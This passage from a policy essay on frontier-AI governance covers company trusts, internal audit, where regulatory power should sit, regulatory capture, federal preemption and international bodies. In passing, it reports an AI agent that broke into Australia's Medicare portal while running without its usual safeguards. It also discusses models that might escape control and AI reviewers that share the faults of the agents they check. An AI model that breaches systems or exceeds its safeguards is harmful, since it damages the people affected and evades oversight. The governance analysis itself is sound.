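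Employees and investors at OpenAI defeated the board by threatening to leave. Mowshowitz's reading is that Anthropic's founders and employees could outvote the trust, so they would not need to make that threat.

### Six weeks without pretraining

In November 2026, Anthropic chose to delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the security of the model's weights and the quality of its alignment. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the announcement by Dario Amodei, who said that no incident had prompted the delay and called it "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

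The decision to delay is some evidence that insiders will accept a cost. A month earlier, Mowshowitz had concluded from the S-1 that Anthropic would not slow down on its own. But the decision didn't test the trust, since nothing in the announcement suggests that trustees or directors had to overrule anyone. Nobody outside the company could have enforced the promise, and management could have ended the delay early. Anthropic also had plenty of money at the time, as Zinner reports that the share sale raised about $117 billion.

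Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the essay announcing the delay is a step in the right direction but does not go far enough. A six-week delay at one company might slow the whole field very little. As a rough example, suppose research on smaller models continues, so the delay sets Anthropic back by only ten days. Suppose also that Anthropic had a one-in-four chance of being the first company to reach the dangerous capability. Otherwise, a rival gets there first, on the same day as it would have without the delay. The average postponement is then 10 × 1/4 = 2.5 days, or less if a rival is close behind Anthropic.

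Counting only the days of delay leaves out part of the benefit. If Anthropic uses the time to make its weights harder to steal, the public gains even if dangerous capabilities arrive on schedule. The example is stronger evidence against the idea that one company can give everyone much more time. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and so probably international coordination.

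### Three lines of defence

Trustees and directors can act only on what they know, and most of that comes from managers. Banks and other large companies try to solve this problem with *three lines of defence*.

| Line | Who | What it could have done before the Medicare breach |
|---|---|---|
| First | Teams that build and run the systems | Put the usual safeguards on the agent |
| Second | Risk and compliance staff | Write a rule for internal agents and check that teams followed it |
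| Third | Internal auditors | Test whether the first two lines worked, and tell the board if they didn't |

*Internal audit* is the third line of defense. The auditors are employees, but they report directly to the board, so a manager can't edit their findings or fire the auditors for reporting bad news. Outside auditors may also report to regulators or investors. Internal auditors know the company better and can inspect it at any time, but they depend on it for their careers.

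In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023), AI governance researcher Jonas Schuett argues that an internal audit team could find ineffective risk management, give the board a more accurate picture of the danger and offer whistleblowers someone to contact. He sees it as an obvious first step that might not be enough. An internal auditor could notice, without being an expert on deceptive models, that OpenAI's safeguards covered the agents it sold but not all the agents it used itself.

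Each of the three lines of defense has to gather its own evidence. If each misses one problem in five, and their mistakes are unrelated, only one problem in 125 gets past all three. If the second and third lines only read the first line's report, one problem in five gets past them all.

A board must also act on what it hears. In 1994 internal auditors at Barings, a British bank, warned that a trader in Singapore, Nick Leeson, was running both the trading and the office that recorded the trades. Management left him in charge of both, and he lost more than £800 million, which destroyed the bank in February 1995. An AI company could reduce the risk of warnings being ignored by giving its board a deadline to answer each serious audit finding in writing, and by sending unanswered findings to a regulator.

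### Ethics boards and AI assistants

An *ethics board* advises on whether the company should do something at all. In *How to design an AI ethics board* (2023), Schuett, Anka Reuel and Alexis Carlier list the main design choices, including who sits on the board, what it is responsible for and whether its decisions bind the company.

The most important choice in designing an ethics board seems to be whether its decisions bind the company. In 2022 Axon, which makes Taser weapons, announced plans for a Taser-carrying drone after most of its ethics board had opposed a trial. The board had no veto, but nine members resigned, which embarrassed Axon into pausing the project. Members can use this tactic only once, and it works only if the company cares about its reputation. A binding veto would be more dependable, although a company that had to grant one might choose more agreeable members.

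Peter Cihon, Schuett and Seth Baum's *Corporate governance of artificial intelligence in the public interest* (2021) describes how workers, investors, journalists and governments can influence a company alongside its managers. One case is Google's decision in 2018 not to renew a military contract, Project Maven, after thousands of employees protested. Employees can make a company either more or less cautious, so they are an unpredictable check on it.

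The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, works on governance aided by AI. AI could help with work like OpenAI's expensive search of its own records. A model could pick out every run in which an agent lacked its usual safeguards and send the list straight to the board. But a developer's own model may share the faults of the agents it reviews, and managers could change its instructions. Auditors could use another company's model and test it by planting violations. If the model finds 40 out of 50, the board knows it misses about a fifth of problems like those.

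### Prudence without authority

Even if Anthropic's trust worked perfectly, people outside the company who might die in an accident would have no part in appointing its trustees. The company's board chose the first trustees, and trustees have chosen the rest. In late 2026 the members were a global health executive, the head of a national security think tank, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve and an astrophysicist. If the trustees accepted a 1% chance of a catastrophe after careful thought, outsiders would still bear a risk that no one with authority over them had approved.

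Defenders of internal oversight reply that only insiders can act fast enough. Anthropic postponed a training run that was due to start the same month, while most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after passage. Insiders also see test results first. The reply is partly right, but governments can also act quickly, as with the June order that took two Anthropic models offline. Officials usually lack information, which evaluators inside the companies could provide.

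The need to act quickly also justifies a power to halt a release much better than a power to proceed with one. A company that holds back its own model puts hardly anyone at risk, so it needs little authority to do so, and a trustee or safety committee should be able to order a halt within hours. Releasing the model exposes everyone else to the danger, and emergencies rarely require it. Insiders could therefore keep the right to halt a release immediately, while a public body that answers to voters decides when the company may resume.

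## National agencies and international bodies

When a company or an official halts a dangerous model, somebody has to decide when it may run again. A government could assign that decision to a court, an independent commission, a unit of a ministry or a task force under the head of government. The choice affects how quickly the decision is made and who could pressure the people making it.

### Four places to put the power

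| | Independent commission | Unit of a ministry | Task force under the head of government | Court |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American example | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | The Commerce Department's AI testing centre | President Trump's "Super Intelligence Force" | The San Francisco court asked to freeze new models |
| Appointment | President nominates, Senate confirms | Minister or senior official | Head of government | President, governor or voters, before the case arises |
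| Removal | Only for neglect or misconduct, at least on paper | At the minister's wish | At the head of government's wish | Very difficult |
| Funding | Legislature, often with fees from industry | The ministry's budget | Usually borrowed staff and money | Legislature |
| Published reasons | Usually compulsory | Often optional | Optional | Compulsory, with some secret parts |
| Appeal | To a court | To the minister, sometimes to a court | Often none | To a higher court |

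The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has five members, and one member's five-year term ends each year. If nobody leaves early, a new president can't appoint a majority until the third year. This makes it hard for a president to get a favoured company's project approved, but the protection may be weaker than it looks. In March 2025 Trump dismissed two members of the Federal Trade Commission, whose statute has similar safeguards, without accusing them of misconduct. That September the Supreme Court let one of the dismissals take effect while the case continued.

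Commissions are also slow, because their members have to hear from the company, meet and vote. In October 2026 Trump chose a faster kind of body, the Super Intelligence Force. ABC News' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that Clayton leads it and that its members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's chief technology officer. The force answers to Trump and his chief of staff. DiMolfetta's *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (2026) adds that it has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, so its report is due in early February 2027.

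A group created by a president can quickly settle questions that two departments might argue about for months. But it may not last beyond that president's time in office, and a company it treats badly may be able to appeal only to that president.

Judges are the hardest to remove from office and must give reasons for their decisions, but they can decide only the cases people bring, and they have no laboratory for testing AI systems. They are better at reviewing an order to halt an AI system than at issuing one. Safety standards should outlast an election, so a commission seems the best body to write them. In an emergency, a commission's vote would take too long, so a single official should be able to order a halt, as long as a judge can review it within days.

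### Who gives the testers their orders

The main civilian AI testers in the United States work at the Commerce Department's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In November 2026, an Associated Press story published by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), reported that the White House wanted more direct contact with them and that CAISSI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The story's sources were two anonymous former officials.

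A month earlier, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) had relayed a report by The Information that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House. They would answer to Michael Kratsios, the head of the White House science office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. The commerce secretary had invited both men to co-manage the centre about six months before. Both stories rest on anonymous sources, but they are consistent with each other.

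Critics told the Associated Press they feared that the White House might alter or mute the centre's findings to please the industry. Others argued that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money, which it needs. Its budget of $10 million a year is about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and OpenAI was spending the same amount every 20 days to search its own records.

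The new reporting line probably matters less than it seems, because the president could already give orders to the commerce secretary, who could give orders to the centre. The centre's leaders already had little protection. The government hired a director in April and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The head of the parent institute has been filling in since.

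The centre has stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, which is the better reason for concern. Congress started asking why in August. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which draws on the Wall Street Journal, links the doubt about publication to Executive Order 14409, the June order on testing models for hacking ability. Some officials thought the order gave a new group work that the centre was already doing.

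If the centre sends a report only to the White House, nobody outside can tell whether someone has softened it, whereas anyone can compare a public report with what officials say later. Congress could largely solve this by requiring the centre to send every finding to a congressional committee the same day and present any classified parts in a closed session.

### Setting the test and marking it

The June order raises a similar problem inside the National Security Agency (NSA). The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the order lets the agency's director both set the standard for a "covered" model and decide which models meet it, with no qualified outsider able to catch a mistake.

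According to the order as the White House published it, the Treasury, the NSA and the civilian cybersecurity agency develop the classified test together. The NSA's director must consult several other officials before making the determination, but none of them can veto it. The order also says that it creates no enforceable rights, so a developer could not rely on it to challenge a decision in court.

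The government has a reasonable case for this design. A model that can find unknown flaws in software is useful to defenders only if they get it quickly, and one official can decide faster than a committee. Publishing the test would show attackers which skills the government fears most, and developers could train models to score just below the threshold. The NSA also has hacking experts whom a new regulator would take years to recruit. The procedure is voluntary, so a wrong decision under the order can't keep a model off the market. This fits the vice president's stated preference for working with companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

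The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that a voluntary procedure could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria are too narrow or if the review is too short. It adds that collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems could make those systems a target. If Congress made the procedure compulsory, the federation's objection would become much more serious, because the same official could then set a secret standard and hold up a product for failing it.

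Keeping the test secret is easier to defend than keeping secret how "trusted partners" are chosen. These organisations get early access to a covered model so they can repair their own systems, but the order sets no criteria for choosing them. A bank that gets access a month before its competitors has an advantage, and a bank that is left out can't find out why. The federation wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology to publish criteria based on what a partner does. An attacker would learn almost nothing from a rule that, for example, a partner must run a large power grid and be able to install repairs within two days.

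The federation also proposes outside assessors from federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. These centres' contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on developers for money. Government agencies would still make the final decision. The federation admits that this would take extra time and resources, but thinks it is manageable because the centres already have secure facilities and staff.

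But the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would choose the assessors. The arrangement would protect the assessors from the developers better than from the agency whose work they were checking. A laboratory funded by another department, such as Energy, would be more independent.

### How an industry captures its regulator

*Regulatory capture* occurs when an industry steers its own regulator. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Suppose a weak rule saves five companies $400 million each a year and costs 250 million people $8 each, so that the savings and the costs both total $2 billion. Each company would gladly hire 50 lobbyists to keep the rule, but hardly anyone would write a letter to oppose it over $8.

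Regulatory capture can happen without bribery, for example when a regulator depends on the industry for information, when officials hope to work there one day, or when a company supplies the first draft of the law. Before the Fukushima accident in 2011, Japan's nuclear safety agency was part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power. A parliamentary inquiry found that the regulators lacked expertise and had let the electricity companies resist and delay new rules.

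The term "regulatory capture" is easy to misuse, since companies sometimes support good rules. A carmaker with excellent brakes may welcome a strict braking standard that also protects pedestrians. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss therefore ask for more than evidence that a company benefits. An accuser should explain what the public interest requires, show that policy has moved away from it and towards the industry's interest, and show that the industry worked to cause this shift.

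### Testing David Sacks's accusation

David Sacks, a venture capitalist and formerly Trump's "AI czar", called Dario Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). In October he had attacked a bill that he said Anthropic had written. In his post, which 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduces, he allowed that some of the ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but warned that a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> training operations would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley and damage start-ups.

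He is probably right about the threshold. A chip capable of 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, running at 40% of that speed, needs about 7 million hours to do 10<sup>25</sup> operations. If chips rent for $2 an hour, that costs about $14 million, which a well-funded start-up could afford.

Anthropic may want the low threshold for reasons other than hurting start-ups. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train. If so, a bill with California's higher threshold would miss many of Anthropic's own products. A low threshold and a minimum company size would together cover Anthropic and spare the start-ups. Lawmakers could learn something about the company's motives by proposing that change.

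The suspicion about motives is reasonable, because a company in the lead could gain from a slowdown that kept every company in its current position. Doescher (2026), in *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top*, argues that Anthropic needs AI to remain an effective oligopoly unless its revenue keeps accelerating. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but points out that Anthropic is winning that competition.

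Whether a slowdown favours the leader depends on its design. If every company could improve its models only at the same fixed rate, the leader would stay ahead. Under Amodei's plan, a company would wait before using a much stronger model to help build its next one, which would probably slow the leader most and give rivals time to catch up.

Trump's objection to the industry's requests was nearly the opposite of Sacks's. In a September post linked in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026), he asked when business leaders had ever called for rules that could drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". Rules that bankrupted the leading companies would not protect their profits.

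The accusation of capture is a much better fit for parts of the draft bill that *Politico* published in October. That draft would have required the government to persuade a judge before it could block a model, and would have overridden state laws without letting the Commerce Department set safety standards. Anthropic was circulating these clauses, which would weaken public control over Anthropic itself. Congress hasn't passed the draft, so it was at most an attempt at capture.

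The same test should apply to Sacks's alternative. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks wants product liability rather than an approval system to discipline AI companies. Relying on liability would leave damages from the largest accidents mostly unpaid, since no developer could cover them, and it would suit people who invest in start-ups. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (BGR, 2026) reports that Trump rejected an earlier version of the June order hours before he was due to sign it, reportedly after Sacks raised concerns. This doesn't show that Sacks was acting for investors, any more than Anthropic's revenue shows that Amodei is insincere. But an industry can also capture a government by persuading it not to regulate, which Carpenter calls "corrosive capture".

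### Remedies and what they cost

Noah (2026) argues in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI* that AI needs regulation, but that the solution shouldn't be left to Anthropic and OpenAI. Excluding the companies completely would also be a mistake, because they know things that officials need to learn. The usual remedies let a regulator listen to an industry without depending on it.

| Remedy | How it helps | What it costs |
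|---|---|---|
| Different bodies write the standard and check compliance | Nobody can hide a bad standard by marking it generously | More staff, and disputes between the two bodies |
| Public criteria | Outsiders can spot favouritism | Companies can aim for the bare minimum |
| Outside assessors | Someone without a stake in the decision checks the evidence | Time, and another body that needs supervising |
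| Limits on moving between agency and industry | Officials have less reason to please a future employer | Fewer experts apply |
| Sunset clauses, which end a law on a set date unless lawmakers renew it | A captured rule can't last forever | A good rule can die too |

Separating promotion from regulation also helps. Congress split the US Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Japan created a separate nuclear regulator in 2012 and restricted its staff from returning to the ministries that promote nuclear power. CAISI would face a similar conflict if it gained the power to block models, because it has "Innovation" in its name and belongs to a department whose job is to help American business.

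Limits on moving between industry and the regulator are harder to impose for AI than for nuclear power, because few people outside the leading companies have worked on frontier models. A ban on hiring from industry would leave an agency with weak testers. A better approach would be to make new officials sell their shares, keep them away from decisions about their old employer, and bar them for, say, two years after they leave from joining any company they oversaw. The agency would have to pay officials more to make up for those limits.

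Sunset clauses can do more harm than good. Renewing a law usually takes 60 votes in the US Senate, as most bills do. If a good safety law has an 80% chance of renewal every five years, its chance of surviving three renewals is only about 51%. An industry that disliked the law could help to block the next renewal vote. Lawmakers could instead require a public review every five years and leave the law in force unless they vote to repeal it. Automatic expiry makes more sense for emergency powers, which officials might otherwise keep long after the emergency.

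### Should federal law override state law?

Congress can pass laws that override state laws on the same subject, which is called *preemption*. A federal *ceiling* prevents states from requiring more than the federal rule does, while a federal *floor* sets a minimum that states can exceed. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, but a ceiling was proposed again in Anthropic's draft and in a Senate draft in September 2026.

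The usual argument for a federal ceiling on state AI rules is that developers sell the same model in every state and would otherwise have to follow 50 different sets of rules. Another argument concerns legitimacy, since California's legislators answer only to Californians, but their rules shape products used everywhere because so many developers work there.

Opponents reply that a federal ceiling may replace strong state laws with weaker ones. In a September letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and 19 other organisations warned Congress against that trade and asked for a floor, with binding government standards and compulsory independent audits. Solender reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson had signalled that the House wouldn't act on AI before the November elections, so state laws were the only frontier AI laws in force in the United States at that point.

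The strength of the argument about 50 sets of rules depends on the rule. A company that meets New York's deadline for reporting an incident will normally meet California's longer one too. Approval is different, because every state that requires it can block a release. If all 50 states did, and each approved a safe model 95% of the time, the chance that all of them would approve it is

0.95<sup>50</sup> ≈ 8%,

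assuming their errors were unrelated. A single national approval therefore makes sense, but there is much less reason to stop states from requiring disclosure or making companies pay for harm.

If a federal law with the SAFE AI Act's 18-month delay cancelled state laws immediately, neither the state nor the federal rules would bind companies until the delay ended. A federal law should override a state duty only when the matching federal duty takes effect.

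### What four international bodies can teach

Even a perfect American agency couldn't stop a dangerous training run in China. People who want international rules for AI usually cite one of four existing bodies as a comparison.

| Body and function | What the comparison assumes | Where it fails for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC): assesses the science | Researchers publish most of the evidence | Companies keep much of it secret, and it dates quickly |
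| International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA): inspects nuclear sites | The danger depends on a scarce material that inspectors can measure | Anyone with a copy of a model can make more, and nobody knows how much computing is too much |
| International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO): sets technical standards | Countries agree on what safe flying requires and can turn away unsafe planes | No accepted safety tests exist, and a model can enter a country as a download |
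| CERN, the European physics laboratory: joint research | Countries can share results that have little immediate commercial or military value | The results could be worth billions or help build weapons |

Scientists on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) review published studies rather than do new research, and governments approve the summary line by line, which makes it hard for them to disown it later. But the IPCC's last full assessment took about eight years. A similar panel for AI would have to report at least yearly and would need access to companies' unpublished test results.

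Inspection works only if it is frequent enough. Suppose a secret project takes *T* months to reach its goal, inspectors visit every *m* months, and each visit has a chance *p* of discovering it. The chance of catching it in time is roughly

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*T*/*m*</sup>.

If each visit has a 50% chance of detecting a prohibited AI training project that takes six months, quarterly visits catch it 75% of the time and monthly visits 98%. If better training methods cut the project to two months, even monthly visits catch it only 75% of the time. The IAEA can plan its visits because it knows that about 8 kilograms of plutonium is enough for a bomb. No comparable figure exists for computing power, although chips are just as easy to count.

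The nuclear comparison also has a political weakness. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons must accept inspections, while the five recognised nuclear powers choose which of their sites to open. An AI agreement that copied this would exempt the United States and China, where most of the leading developers are. Inspectors also can't force a country to comply. North Korea expelled them in 2002 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

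Members of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) can act on its standards, although ICAO itself cannot ground a plane. When the United States finds that a country's safety oversight falls short of these standards, it stops that country's airlines from adding American routes. Governments could likewise deny chips or access to their markets to developers from countries without proper AI oversight. This would influence companies that want foreign business, but not a group that had already downloaded a model's weights.

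An international laboratory, like CERN, for building frontier models could speed up the dangerous work it was meant to control, and would hold a great deal of power. Joint research on safety tests looks more promising. Every government needs a reliable way to measure whether a model might escape control, and sharing a test would reveal fewer commercial secrets than sharing a model.

### The United Nations, Washington and Beijing

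In August 2025 the United Nations General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI that resembles the IPCC. Its 40 experts serve in a personal capacity and publish a yearly summary of the evidence. The Assembly also created a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments and other groups can discuss that evidence, and scheduled the first meeting for Geneva in July 2026. Neither body can inspect a company or set a binding limit, and both leave out military uses. The dialogue has the advantage of being open to every country, including those that will never train a frontier model.

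The United States and China, the two countries that matter most for frontier training, have been holding their own talks. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The channel does not limit what either country builds, but it is useful even between rivals. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese power company, for example, a quick explanation could stop Beijing from treating it as an attack.

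Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. China's account said that AI should always remain under human control. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks.

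The talks show that both governments are willing to discuss limits. That is some progress, since Trump wrote in September that China would do "absolutely nothing" to stand in AI's way. But neither country can check whether the other is keeping an unwritten promise.

In the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, published on 28 July 2026, employees of AI companies asked the US government to back an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The letter had more than 1,100 signatures by one count and more than 1,300 by another. The signatories did not call for an immediate pause. Tools for slowing down would have to include some way for each side to check the other.

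That order seems right, because a government that can't verify a slowdown will hesitate to agree to one. The signatories know the technology well, and many work for companies that could lose money in a slowdown, so their concern deserves weight. But they have no more authority than their employers to decide how fast AI should advance, and tools for slowing down could go unused if no government decides when to use them.

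### Countries left outside a small agreement

An agreement between the United States and China would be far easier to negotiate than one among 193 countries, and could cover most frontier training. But it would let two governments decide how much danger everyone else must live with. Australians had no say in the rules for the AI agent that broke into their Medicare portal, and such an agreement wouldn't have given them one.

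Some outsiders have bargaining power. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines needed to print the most advanced chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of those chips. The Dutch and Taiwanese governments could demand a seat in return for helping to enforce a limit. Poorer countries such as Kenya and Peru lack this leverage, so the agreement would need to give them rights.

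The least demanding option would be to give non-members a right to information. Members could promise to warn a country within three days if an AI agent has entered its systems, whether or not that country has signed. They could also send the UN panel the safety findings they exchange with each other. Non-members would still have no influence over the limits.

An AI agreement could also let countries that did not found it earn a vote. Twelve countries signed the Antarctic Treaty in 1959, and seventeen more have since gained a say in its decisions by doing substantial research in Antarctica. This rule rewards commitment but favours countries that can afford polar research, and in the 1980s Malaysia led complaints at the United Nations that a small group of rich countries was running the continent. The same rule would be worse for AI, because it would encourage countries to build frontier models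 to get a vote. An AI agreement could instead give votes to countries that supply inspectors, host data centres under inspection or help to develop tests.

The Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer has a fairer rule. If its members can't all agree on a change to its limits, they can adopt one by a two-thirds vote. That vote must include majorities of both the developing and the developed countries, so neither group can outvote the other.

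An AI agreement could require a double majority only for loosening a limit on training. The countries that build frontier models could tighten the limit by themselves, since restraint exposes other countries to little danger, but they would need the consent of a majority of the others to allow riskier training. A limit could then stay too strict after the danger had passed and delay medicines or cheap teaching that poor countries want, though those countries would at least have a vote on whether the benefits were worth the risk.
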